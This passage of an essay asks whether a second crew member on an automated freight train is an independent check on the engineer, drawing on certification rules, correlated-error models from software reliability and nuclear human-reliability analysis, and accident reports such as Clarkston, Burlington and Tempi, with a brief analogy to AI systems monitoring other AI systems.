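# Is a second qualified person on a highly automated train an independent check?

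## Who is in the cab and what the automation does

Most freight trains in the United States have a crew of two. The engineer drives, and the conductor is in charge of the train and also watches the signals and speed to catch the engineer's mistakes. Onboard computers now do some of that watching too, and on many lines they will brake a train that is about to pass a red signal. Railroads, unions and regulators disagree about whether trains still need the second person, and the answer depends partly on how well one crew member can check the other. Two people who learned the same rules from the same employer, work the same hours and look at the same screens may miss the same things. If they do, the second person adds less safety than an independent observer would. Designers of safeguards for autonomous AI agents have a similar problem when they set a second AI, or a human reviewer, to watch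 the first.

### The two jobs

The engineer performs nearly every action that controls the train's movement. The conductor keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and other people outside the cab, and deals with anything unusual, such as a mechanical breakdown. This description comes from *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a rule requiring two people on most trains. According to the court, the typical crew shrank from around five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s as technology changed. Diesel locomotives had already eliminated the need for a fireman, and a radio device on the last car later replaced the crew members who rode in the caboose. The conductor had usually been one of them, at the far end of the train from the engineer, so the conductor's role as a second observer in the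 cab is fairly recent.

The second person on a freight train also does physical work. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) notes that some freight trains are now nearly three miles long. When one stops with a fault, somebody has to walk back along it. A second person can also set the hand brakes that hold a standing train, which a lone engineer often can't do without breaking the rules on leaving equipment unattended. This work is valuable, but it has no bearing on whether the conductor's judgement is independent of the engineer's, because a conductor who misreads the same signals as the engineer can still do it.

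### Is the second person qualified for the same job?

A second qualified person is partly an independent check. Engineers and conductors hold separate federal certificates, under parts 240 and 242 of the railroad safety regulations, but the two rules are very similar. The engineers' rule dates from 1991, and the conductors' rule came twenty years later, after Congress ordered it in the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 2008. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Conductor Certification* (2011), the agency's first draft closely followed the engineers' rule. The eyesight standards and the pass marks for hearing are the same, and the agency derived the knowledge test and the unannounced checks on the job from the engineers' versions. The agency's 2019 proposal, *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers; Miscellaneous Revisions*, set out to bring the engineers' rule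 into line with the conductors'.

The government sets the criteria for certifying conductors and engineers, but each railroad trains, tests and certifies its own people. A conductor must pass a test on operating rules, timetable instructions, federal regulations and the physical layout of the line. The engineer alongside will normally have passed a test written by the same company on much the same material. If the company teaches a rule badly, it probably teaches it badly to both.

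The biggest difference between an engineer's certification and a conductor's is in driving. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualification and Certification of Locomotive Engineers* requires a railroad's program for engineers to include a procedure for testing skill as well as knowledge. New conductors are also evaluated in the field, but on conductors' tasks. Someone who holds only a conductor's certificate has therefore shown that they know what a yellow signal requires and where the next signal is, but not that they can tell from the feel of a ten-thousand-ton train on a downgrade whether the engineer has begun braking soon enough.

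One provision on route knowledge comes close to requiring independence. A conductor who does not know a stretch of main track must normally have a helper who does, and that helper cannot be the engineer. The Federal Railroad Administration relaxed this rule off the main track, such as in yards, where an engineer who is also certified as a conductor may be the helper. There, the conductor may learn the track from the engineer whose driving the conductor is supposed to check.

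Many conductors can also drive the train. American railroads draw most of their engineers from among their conductors, generally in order of seniority, and an engineer may return to conductor's work when traffic falls and driving jobs are scarce. This overlap existed before conductor certification did. The contents list of the Federal Railroad Administration's *Engineer Certification Reference Guide* (2000) has an entry for a "Conductor who is also a Certified Engineer". The number of such people is harder to establish. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Conductor Certification* (2024), a paperwork filing that shares its title with the 2011 rule, counts 41,000 conductors, but that total doesn't show how many of them could take over the controls.

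The 2011 rule shows which duties regulators think the two jobs share. Someone certified as both engineer and conductor who loses the conductor certificate for passing a stop signal, speeding, missing a brake test or entering track without permission may not drive during the suspension either. If the offence was mishandling a hand-operated switch, they may still drive. Obeying signals and speed limits are therefore shared duties, and the conductor is also supposed to catch the engineer's mistakes in both.

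So "a second qualified person" can mean quite different pairings:

- An engineer with a conductor who holds only the conductor's certificate. The conductor knows the rules and the line but has never qualified to drive. Since promotion usually goes by seniority, this conductor will often be the junior of the two.
- An engineer with a conductor who also holds an engineer's certificate. This conductor can judge the braking as well as the signal, and could bring the train in if the engineer collapsed. The conductor has also had the engineer's training, and perhaps picked up the engineer's habits.
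- Two engineers, for instance an instructor and a trainee. An instructor who fails to act against a violation can lose certification under the Code of Federal Regulations, though a warning to the trainee is enough to satisfy the duty.

Further down this list, the second person is better at spotting a driving error but also more like the first, and so more likely to miss the same errors. The certification rules don't establish which effect is stronger. A conductor who has never driven may miss late braking through inexperience, while a fellow engineer may miss it because braking that late has always worked for them too.

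### What the machines do

Three kinds of equipment share the cab with the crew, and each covers a different failure.

The simplest is the alerter, which guards against an engineer who has fallen asleep or collapsed. It monitors whether the engineer is moving certain controls. If nothing changes for a set time, warning lights and sounds begin and grow more insistent. The engineer can silence them by moving a control or pressing a reset button. If neither happens, the alerter applies the brakes and stops the train. Below 20 mph, the interval before the first warning is between 110 and 130 seconds, according to the Federal Railroad Administration. At higher speeds, the federal standard sets it at 2,400 seconds divided by the speed in miles per hour, plus or minus ten seconds, or about 40 seconds at 60 mph. At any speed above 20 mph, the train therefore covers roughly two-thirds of a mile between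 the engineer's last movement and the first alarm. A reset shows only that somebody pressed a button, so the alerter will not stop a train whose engineer is awake but has misread a signal.

Positive train control, or PTC, is meant to guard against misread signals. Congress required it in the same 2008 law that required conductor certification, and since the end of 2020 it has been running on about 58,000 miles of route, less than half the national network. In the version most freight railroads use, the crew log in before departure and confirm the train's length and weight, and the onboard computer downloads a map of the line with its speed limits, work zones and current movement permissions. During the trip, the computer works out the train's position from satellite signals and the turning of the wheels, while trackside radios transmit what the signals are showing and how the switches are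 set. The computer keeps recalculating the train's stopping distance from its speed, its weight and the gradient, and compares that with the distance to the next place where the train must stop or slow down. When the margin gets small, the cab display shows a warning with a countdown. If the engineer doesn't brake enough, the computer applies the brakes.

The engineer drives the train, and PTC intervenes only near the edge of what is safe. The crew remain responsible for anything not covered by the map or the trackside radios, and for the whole job when the system is out of service. They also supply some of its data. If the recorded weight of the train is wrong, the predicted stopping distance will be wrong too, and the screen won't show either person the error.

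The equipment that does drive the train is called an energy management system. The two common products are Wabtec's Trip Optimizer and New York Air Brake's LEADER, which railroads bought mainly to save fuel. The software computes the speed to hold at each point from the train's makeup, the hills and curves ahead, and the speed limits. Once the engineer engages it, it controls the throttle and the dynamic brake, which slows the train by using the traction motors as generators. The basic versions follow a speed plan and don't account for signals, so the engineer has to resume control for a yellow or a red. Newer versions use PTC data and can handle some stops and starts.

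While the software controls the throttle, the engineer no longer makes the small control movements that would reset the alerter, and has to press the button to reset it. More importantly, the engineer and conductor are now both monitoring a machine. The conductor's task becomes noticing what the engineer has missed, which is harder to see from the next seat than a hand on the wrong lever.

An international scale, drawn up for metros and since borrowed for main lines, sorts trains by how much of this work people still do.

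| Grade of automation | Driving | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A driver, by sight, with no automatic protection | Driver |
| 1 | A driver, with a system that brakes the train if it exceeds its limits | Driver |
| 2 | The system starts, runs and stops the train; the driver watches the track and takes over when needed | Driver in the cab |
| 3 | The system | An attendant, but no driver in the cab |
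| 4 | The system, including emergencies | Nobody required |

American freight under PTC is at grade 1. It has some features of grade 2 where energy management software controls the throttle, and is closer to grade 0 on lines with no automatic protection. The mining company Rio Tinto's crewless iron-ore trains in Western Australia are at grade 4. An American freight train is therefore "highly automated" for only part of its journey, where software drives and PTC supervises. An engineer can go from one of those stretches to fully manual running during a single shift, with the same conductor.

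### One approach to a stop signal

Suppose a loaded train is running at 50 mph toward a red signal. A yellow signal two miles before the red one means the crew must be ready to stop at the next signal. If nobody brakes, the train will cover those two miles in just under two and a half minutes, and it may need a mile or more to stop.

The first chance to catch an error comes at the yellow signal. The engineer sits on the right of the cab and the conductor on the left, so on a left-hand curve the conductor may see the signal first. Their views differ only slightly, though, because both look through the same windshield in the same fog or glare. Railroad operating rules commonly have the crew call signals aloud to each other. If the engineer takes the yellow for a green and the conductor has already read it as yellow, their conflicting calls expose the mistake. But a conductor who was filling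 in a form, heard "clear", and looked up expecting a green may make the same mistake.

Over the next minute the engineer should start to brake. An engineer who read the yellow signal correctly may still forget it, perhaps because the dispatcher came on the radio. The conductor can hear whether air is escaping from the brake valve, feel whether the train is slowing, and see the speed if there is a display on that side of the cab. Where PTC is working, its screen shows the red signal ahead and starts a countdown, and both of them can hear the alarm. A conductor who speaks up at this stage may only be repeating the PTC warning.

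Federal certification also requires only that the conductor speak up. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for revoking certification*, a conductor in the cab loses certification for failing to take "appropriate action" when the engineer runs a stop signal or exceeds the speed limit by 10 mph or more. Warning the engineer counts as appropriate action. A conductor outside the cab is responsible for a missed stop signal only if he or she knew what it was showing, and meets the duty on speed by following the operating rules. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Miscellaneous Revisions to the Qualification and Certification of Conductors* (2026) dealt with electronic certificates and hearings and did not change this duty.

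If the warning gets no response, the only control within the conductor's reach is the emergency brake valve, which can't be applied gently. Pulling it on a long train can throw the cars hard against each other, so a conductor who is unsure whether the engineer is just braking late has a reason to wait. But if the conductor waits until the red signal comes into view half a mile away, a train still doing 50 mph will reach it in 36 seconds, and even the emergency brake may not stop it in time. To prevent the accident, the check has to happen a mile or more earlier, when the only evidence of an error is that the train has passed a yellow signal and isn't slowing.

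On most such approaches the engineer reads the yellow, brakes and stops, and the conductor's agreement doesn't change the outcome. Counting those runs would make almost any second person look like an excellent check. The measure that matters is the share of the engineer's unnoticed mistakes that the second person catches.

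## How much a second check adds when errors are shared

Suppose an engineer misses one in every hundred signals that call for braking, and a conductor watching alone would also miss one in a hundred. If the conductor's check is independent, both miss the same signal once in 10,000. But those two miss rates also fit a conductor who misses exactly the signals that the engineer misses. That pair misses one signal in a hundred, no better than the engineer alone. Most real crews presumably fall somewhere in between, and the correlation between their misses measures where. (The 1% is a round number for the arithmetic, not a measured rate for train crews.)

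### From correlation to joint misses

Score each person 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Each score has an average of p, the miss rate, and a variance of p(1 − p). The two scores multiplied together come to 1 only when both people miss, so the average of that product is the probability of a joint miss. Subtracting p² from it gives the covariance, and dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, ρ:

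ρ = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

Rearranged, this becomes:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The term p² is the joint miss rate if errors are independent, and the rest is the increase from shared errors. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.00297, or about 1 in 326. A correlation of 0.3, which would look modest in many settings, produces about thirty times as many joint misses here as independence would.

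Dividing the joint miss rate by p gives the conditional miss rate, which is the chance that the conductor also misses a signal the engineer has missed. It equals p + ρ(1 − p), or 31% in this example, so the conductor catches 69 of every 100 signals the engineer misses, compared with 99 if their errors were independent. When p is small, the conditional miss rate is nearly equal to ρ, so it hardly depends on how careful the conductor is in general. If better training halved both people's miss rates to 0.5% but ρ stayed at 0.3, joint misses would fall by only about half, to 1 in 659, whereas independent errors would bring a fall of three-quarters.

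The conductor in this example is still well worth having, since the crew now misses one signal in 326 instead of one in 100. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a comparable result from a 1985 experiment in which professional programmers built a main program and a backup to commercial standards. The backup masked about 70% of the failures the main program would have had alone, a conditional miss rate of roughly 30%.

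### Signals that are hard for everyone

Two people can make correlated errors even if they never influence each other. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved this for systems in which several programs, written separately to the same specification, vote on each answer. The mathematics applies equally to people.

Take a particular case x, such as one signal in one set of conditions, and let θ(x) be the share of qualified people who would get it wrong. Two people chosen separately both get it wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the cases that come up gives:

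P(both miss) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance in difficulty can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. If difficulty varies at all, the two people miss the same case more often than they would if their misses were independent, even though neither affects the other on any given case. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of coins. In one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and in another 60%. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

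When errors are rare, shared causes can remove most of the benefit of a second check. Suppose 99% of signals are easy, and each person misses them with probability 0.001. The other 1% are hard to see, perhaps because they are half hidden by a bridge or set against a low sun, and each person misses them with probability 0.9. Each person's overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.9, or about 1%. The rate at which both miss the same signal is 0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.9², or about 1 in 123. The second person misses about 81% of the signals the first person missed.

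The engineer and conductor tend to miss the same signals even though neither has distracted or reassured the other. About 90% of each person's misses fall on the hard signals, so a signal the engineer misses is very likely a hard one, and the conductor will probably miss it too. A third person of the same kind would also miss nine in ten of the hard signals, so adding one would only improve the joint miss rate to 1 in 137. Moving the hard signals to where people can see them would reduce joint misses far more.

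Smaller differences in difficulty can also matter. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which even the hardest inputs caused only 10% of the programs to fail. Five programs deciding by majority vote failed about a hundred times less often than one program. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed more than 100,000 times less often.

### Checkers who find different things hard

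Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both checkers come from the same population, so a signal that is hard for one is equally hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. They gave each method of working its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

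P(both miss) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance between two checkers' errors can be negative if the cases that defeat one are easy for the other. The pair then misses fewer cases than two independent checkers would. Suppose the engineer and conductor each still have a hard 1% of signals that they miss nine times in ten, but the two sets don't overlap. Each person still misses about 1% of signals overall, but both miss the same signal only about once in 53,000, roughly a fifth as often as independent checkers would.

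Littlewood and Miller showed that this is possible in theory, but Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it for a real system. Their practical conclusion is weaker and easier to defend. Two checkers using different methods should have fewer joint misses than two equally reliable checkers using the same method, because different methods are unlikely to have exactly the same hard cases.

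The condition about individual reliability matters because a very different checker may also be a worse one. Suppose a fellow engineer misses 1% of signals overall but 31% of those the first engineer missed, while a conductor who has never driven misses 5% of signals, independently of the first engineer's errors. The conductor misses five times as many signals overall but is the better check, catching 95% of the first engineer's misses against the fellow engineer's 69%. If the conductor missed half of all cases of late braking, however, the fellow engineer would be the better check on those.

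PTC's method differs much more from the engineer's than the conductor's does. Fog and glare don't affect PTC, and a wrong train weight that misleads it might not mislead an engineer who can feel how heavily the train is running. Even so, Littlewood and colleagues warn against assuming that safety systems fail independently just because they work on different principles. The designers of two such systems may have overlooked the same situation.

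Keeping checkers different can also mean keeping them apart, which has drawbacks. Boeing decided against separately developed versions of the flight software for its 777 because separate development would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication was an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Train crews face a similar trade-off when they call signals aloud, because a call can expose one person's mistake or lead the other to accept it.

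### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The best-known test of the independence assumption used computer programs, which are not affected by conversation, fatigue or reliance on a colleague. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. They then ran all 27 versions on a million further test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests.

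Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, more than one would have failed on about 127 tests. More than one actually failed on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Some pairs of programs shared far more failures than others. Program 8 failed on 323 tests. Program 20, written at the other university, failed on fewer than one test in a thousand overall but on all 323 of those, so it would have caught none of program 8's failures. In the other direction, program 8 failed on only 35% of the tests that program 20 failed, so the conditional miss rate depends on which program is the checker. Programs 6 and 22 were close to independent, sharing 15 failures when about 11 would be expected by chance.

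Programmers can also make the same mistake without their programs failing at the same time. Four programmers wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which rounding makes false in borderline cases. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but more than one of them failed on the same test only eight times. Knight and Leveson also found joint failures caused by seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. For a train crew, this means that comparing two people's training records can't establish how often they will miss the same signal, and someone has to count how often they do.

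Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the multi-version approach, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections at length in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics complained of classroom programmers, a casual development process, a small problem and too few acceptance tests. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own six-program study, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

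Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that the Los Angeles team had published no failure rates. They also argued that the team's 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ. A later NASA study of 20 programs also rejected the assumption that they failed independently, and its team included one of Knight and Leveson's critics.

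Knight and Leveson had a stronger case than their critics that separately written programs do not fail independently. The critics' point about scale still has some force, since the participants were students writing short programs, and Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other applications. But experience offered no obvious protection against shared failures, as one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience shared failures with a student who had none.

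Both sides could also cite how much the extra programs helped. Groups of three programs deciding by majority vote failed on about 1 test in 25,000 on average, roughly seventeen times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1 in a million. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that high costs later confined the technique mostly to safety-critical systems, but that language models have made extra versions cheap and people are experimenting with it again.

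### The nuclear industry's dependence levels

Nobody can run a million tests on two people in a control room. Even showing with 99% confidence that both people miss the same signal no more than once in 10,000 would take about 46,000 signals in a row without both missing one. Nuclear safety analysts have therefore relied on standard values from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), a manual of methods and estimated error probabilities for assessing reactor operators.

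The handbook defines five levels of dependence between one human action and the next. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second action fails, given that the first has failed. In the formulas, p is the second action's failure rate on its own. The table applies them to two people who each fail 1% of the time on their own.

| Dependence | Formula | Conditional miss rate | Joint misses | Equivalent ρ |
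|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 6% | 1 in 1,681 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 15% | 1 in 660 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 50.5% | 1 in 198 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 | 1 |

Each formula is the conditional miss rate p + ρ(1 − p) with a particular value of ρ, so the handbook offers a choice of five correlations. Swain and Guttmann used judgement to choose the values, which come to about 5%, 15% and 50% for small p, as convenient points on a scale rather than fitting them to counts of errors by pairs of people. An analyst must also use judgement to decide which level suits the situation, based on factors such as how close together the two people work and how similar they are.

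Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, object that these discrete levels don't cover the range of possible dependence consistently. For a checker who misses 1% alone, the levels include no conditional miss rate between 1% and 6%, or between 50.5% and 100%. An engineer and conductor who share a cab, a rulebook and a shift could reasonably count as moderately or highly dependent, and choosing high rather than moderate more than triples the expected number of joint misses. An analyst can use the handbook to record a guess about a crew in a disciplined way, but the measurement is still missing.

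### Five ways for a pair to fail together

A correlation of 0.3 could come from very different problems, which need different remedies. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) divides related failures into those with a common external cause and those in which one failure causes another. In a cab, the common causes are mainly the crew's physical state, information and training. The two people can also weaken each other's work, and a second person who notices an error may fail to act on it.

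Fatigue is the clearest example of a shared physical state, since the engineer and conductor often started work at the same hour after the same short night. Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies here too, with trips rather than signals as the hard cases. Suppose both people are exhausted on 2% of trips and each miss 30% of signals on those trips, but only 0.4% on other trips. Each person's overall miss rate is again about 1%, and the second person misses 18% of the signals the first missed. An average over all trips would make the pair look much safer than they are when both are exhausted.

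When both people have the same wrong information, such as a false train weight, the chance that the second misses an error the first has missed can approach 100%, however alert they are. Norman's *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) gives the mechanical example of a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed that part cut every line.

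Shared training and expectation can mislead people even when the information in front of them is correct. Knight and Leveson's programmers all had the correct specification, but more than one of them handled only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. On the railroad, two people may have learned the same wrong reading of an unusual signal, or they may have passed a signal at green on every trip for months, so both see green when it is yellow.

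The second person may also check less carefully because somebody else is responsible too. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure, partly because of this effect, which he called social shirking. Laboratory experiments on social loafing test the idea directly. Norman suspects that something similar happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. That is speculation about a single accident, and the reviewers might equally have shared a blind spot. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted Sagan's central point that guards affect one another's performance, while duplicate machine parts do not affect each other in this way. Bunn extended the point to any safety-critical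 job where managers must decide how many people to assign.

In *Check Mate*, Watson and Sides (2018) reviewed two-person checks for a British nuclear operator. They found that checks had become habitual, that staff assumed someone else would spot any error, and that people hesitated to challenge a colleague who outranked them. The same deference would weaken a junior conductor's check on a senior engineer. Watson and Sides also quote a nuclear-industry definition under which an independent verifier works at a different time and place from the person who did the task. Someone who watches alongside, as a conductor does, is a "peer checker", whose purpose is to stop an error as it happens. A verifier who arrived later would be more independent, but could not stop a train from passing a red signal.

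Hospitals have a similar difficulty with double-checking medicines. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) distinguishes checks in which the second person works from scratch from "primed" checks, in which the first person shares information that can bias the second towards confirming an error. The same article cites a 2020 review that found too little evidence to conclude that double checks lead to fewer medication errors than single ones, though this doesn't rule out a benefit.

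The engineer may also take more risks because a backup exists, which Sagan calls overcompensation. The formulas can be used to calculate how much overcompensation would cancel the benefit of a second person. If the conductor misses 31% of what the engineer misses, the engineer's own miss rate would have to rise from 1% to 3.3% before the pair did worse than a careful engineer alone. If the conductor misses 81%, a rise to just over 1.2% is enough. A second person can therefore make a train less safe, but this is likely only where errors are already strongly correlated or the engineer becomes much less careful.

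Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found a compatible result in a simulation of a generic security system. Adding guards could make the system worse because of common-cause errors, and shirking added to the damage, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. Ghaffarzadegan took the behavioural assumptions from Sagan, so the results show what those assumptions imply but can't confirm that real guards behave that way.

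Finally, the second person may notice the error but act too late or not at all. The software models leave this out because they assume that either program can trigger a shutdown on its own, whereas a conductor has to persuade the engineer or pull the emergency brake. If the conductor notices 69% of the engineer's misses but acts in time on only four-fifths of those, the share that goes uncorrected rises from 31% to 45%. More rest or better training in reading signals would not help in those extra cases, but a brake that the conductor could apply gently might.

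## What accident investigations show about the second person

When a train with two people in the cab runs past a red signal and hits something, investigators try to work out why neither person stopped it. Their reports describe these joint misses in far more detail than a formula can. Investigators sometimes find a condition that affected both people, such as a sleep disorder or a mistaken idea of the route, and sometimes find nothing that links the two failures. Independent checkers also occasionally fail together, so a joint miss is evidence of correlated errors only if something connects the two people's mistakes.

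The seven accidents discussed here differ in who was available to catch the error.

| Accident | Who could have caught the error | The error |
|---|---|---|
| Clarkston, Michigan, 2001 | Conductor in the cab | Freight train passed a stop signal |
| Waterfall, New South Wales, 2003 | Guard at the rear of the train | Passenger train sped into a curve after the driver collapsed |
| Chatsworth, California, 2008 | Nobody else in the cab | Passenger train passed a red signal |
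| Burlington, Ontario, 2012 | Second engineer and a trainee | Passenger train took a 15 mph crossover at 67 mph |
| Goodwell, Oklahoma, 2012 | Conductor in the cab | Freight train ignored three signals in a row |
| DuPont, Washington, 2017 | Conductor learning the route | Passenger train took a 30 mph curve at 78 mph |
| Tempi, Greece, 2023 | Cab crew of the passenger train | Station master sent the train onto the wrong track |

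### Asleep at the same time

Just before six in the morning on 15 November 2001, a freight train near Clarkston rolled past a stop signal at the end of a siding and hit a train on the main line, killing both of that train's crew members. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, found in *Collision of Two Canadian National/Illinois Central Railway Trains Near Clarkston, Michigan* (2002) that fatigue had probably incapacitated both the engineer and the conductor of the train that failed to stop.

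The engineer had been driving trains since 1974 and had taken one into the same siding about a week earlier. The conductor had been in his job since 1980. The stop signal was visible along the whole 1.35 miles of the siding. The train reached 16 mph there, against a limit of 10, and even at that speed the crew had about five minutes to see the signal. To stop in time, the engineer needed to start braking about halfway along the siding. He last moved the throttle 107 seconds before the collision and never braked. The conductor had his own emergency brake valve, but investigators found no sign that he had tried to use it or had questioned the engineer. The railroad's rules required the two to call out signals to each other, but the engineer said they had not talked at all on the way to the siding or through it.

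Both men had, or very probably had, obstructive sleep apnoea, a disorder in which the airway closes repeatedly during sleep and leaves people tired however long they sleep. A specialist had warned the engineer in 1998 that he might fall asleep while driving a train. His own doctor had urged him to visit a sleep clinic, most recently about a week before the collision, but he had not gone. The conductor had been diagnosed with severe apnoea and slept with a machine that holds the airway open. He had never had the overnight test that determines the right pressure for it, and had complained that he still snored and felt tired.

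Their tiredness had partly separate causes, since one man's apnoea did not cause the other's and their schedules differed. The engineer nearly always started at 7:30 in the evening, while the conductor was on call and in the previous month had never started at the same time two days running. On this trip, though, both had been working the same night shift for more than ten hours. They also had the same employer, whose medical examination missed both men's apnoea because the form had no question about sleep. Federal medical standards covered only engineers' sight and hearing, and neither man had to tell the railroad about his condition.

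The NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration to require a standard form that covered sleep problems. More than ten years later, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2013) marked the regulator's response unacceptable and replaced the request with a broader one.

Investigators have blamed several other collisions on whole crews falling asleep. At Corona, California, in 1990, the NTSB found that the engineer was asleep and that the conductor and a brakeman probably were too, so even a third person made no difference. The trade magazine ISHN (2012) reported that both crew members of a coal train fell asleep before it hit a standing train near Red Oak, Iowa, in 2011. The causes at Hoxie, Arkansas, in 2014 were similar to those at Clarkston. Progressive Railroading reported the NTSB's conclusion that the engineer had probably fallen asleep because of inadequately treated apnoea, and the conductor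 because of his constantly changing shifts. Both were also working in the early morning, when people are sleepiest.

These collisions fit Eckhardt and Lee's account of correlated errors, with night trips as the hard cases. The second person is least reliable as a check on the trips where the engineer most needs one.

### Three engineers and one signal

On a sunny afternoon in February 2012, a VIA Rail passenger train left Aldershot station and accelerated for just over two minutes towards a crossover, a pair of switches that takes a train from one track to the next. The crew were almost certainly awake. The locomotive overturned at Burlington and hit a building, killing all three people in the cab.

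All three people in the cab were qualified engineers. VIA normally has two, one driving and the other doing the conductor's job. The third was a trainee, recently hired from another railway and a few weeks from finishing VIA's training. The driver had worked as an engineer for 28 years, his colleague for 25 and the trainee for nine. The trainee had already earned the perfect score VIA required on its test of signal rules.

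The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R12T0038 (Burlington)* states that the last signal before the crossover had been in clear view for at least two minutes. Investigators thought it unlikely that the crew had failed to notice it, partly because three people would each have had to miss it. It would be extremely rare for all three to miss the same signal independently, so it is more likely that something misled them all together.

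The TSB found several things that could have done so. VIA trains leaving Aldershot on that track had a clear signal more than 99% of the time, so all three engineers had good reason to expect one. An earlier signal had required them to approach the next one at no more than 15 mph, but they then spent six minutes at the station with nothing in the cab to remind them of the restriction.

The signal was also easy to misread. It showed a steady red light above a flashing yellow and a flashing green. The same lights with the red at the bottom allow a train to continue at full speed. In daylight, the flashing lights would have stood out more than the steady red one.

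Other information also misled the crew. Before the trip, a colleague had told them that a passenger in a wheelchair would get off at Oakville. They would have known that this usually meant arriving on track 1, and that VIA trains normally crossed over to it further on, through switches with a 45 mph limit. The traffic controller had instead chosen the slower crossover to take the train around a repair crew, and had not told the engineers. Controllers avoid giving such warnings because they can create false expectations. The TSB had seen this happen in 2010 at Saint-Charles-de-Bellechasse, Quebec, where a VIA crew knew the position of an oncoming train and so did not expect to enter a siding. Their train entered it at about 64 mph, more than four times the limit.

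At Burlington, the crew then saw the repair workers on the track ahead and sounded the horn. Seeing them should have made the crew wonder whether the train was supposed to be on that track. The TSB thought the crew more likely assumed that the workers had strayed or were relying on a lookout to warn them of trains. Canadian National, which controlled the track, had banned the lookout method there two months earlier but had not told VIA's crews. All three engineers could therefore misunderstand the workers' presence in the same way, even though it might have corrected their mistake.

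The TSB's *The February 2012 VIA Rail train 92 derailment in Burlington, Ontario* (2013) stressed that the three crew members had more than 80 years of railway experience between them. That experience may have made this kind of error more likely. Someone new to the line would not have known what the signal usually showed, and might have paid more attention to the lights. But a newcomer would also be a poor judge of where to start braking, which is why railways don't choose second engineers who are unfamiliar with the line.

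Automatic speed control, which does not depend on the crew's expectations, would probably have prevented the derailment. The TSB ran a similar sequence of signals through an Amtrak simulator fitted with such a system. The system held the simulated train to between 20 and 30 mph as it left the station, then slowed it further at the last signal.

The TSB also doubted that a third person necessarily makes a cab safer. A post between the windows may block the view of signals from the middle seat, and three people may talk more or leave the checking to one another (social loafing). The TSB listed these effects as general risks, not as causes of the derailment, and nobody knows whether they occurred in this cab.

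Nobody knows what any of the three saw. The locomotive had no voice recorder, so investigators couldn't tell who had called the signal, or whether anyone had. The TSB attributed the error to the whole crew only because Canadian rules make everyone in the cab equally responsible for signals. One engineer may have read the signal correctly and said nothing, or accepted a colleague's wrong call. The engineer doing the conductor's job had also taken drugs that can cause drowsiness, but the TSB could not determine whether they had affected him. A shared misreading is still the best explanation, because nobody applied the brakes or began to reduce the throttle until about four seconds before the crossover, and even then only the throttle was reduced.

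### A mistake outside the cab

A station master made the original mistake at Tempi. According to the official Greek investigation, EODASAAM's *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025), passenger train IC-62 left Larissa for Thessaloniki at 23:05 on 28 February 2023 with 352 people on board. About 15 minutes later, it collided with a freight train coming the other way. The crash killed 46 passengers and 11 staff, according to Euronews (2025).

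The station master could have set the route with an automated method, which would have put every switch in the right position. Instead, he had the switches set manually and forgot one, Railway Gazette reported from the investigation. *Learning from the Tempi accident* (Accou, 2025), a presentation for the European Union's rail agency, begins with two facts: the trains were heading towards each other on one track, and the station master had not used the automated method.

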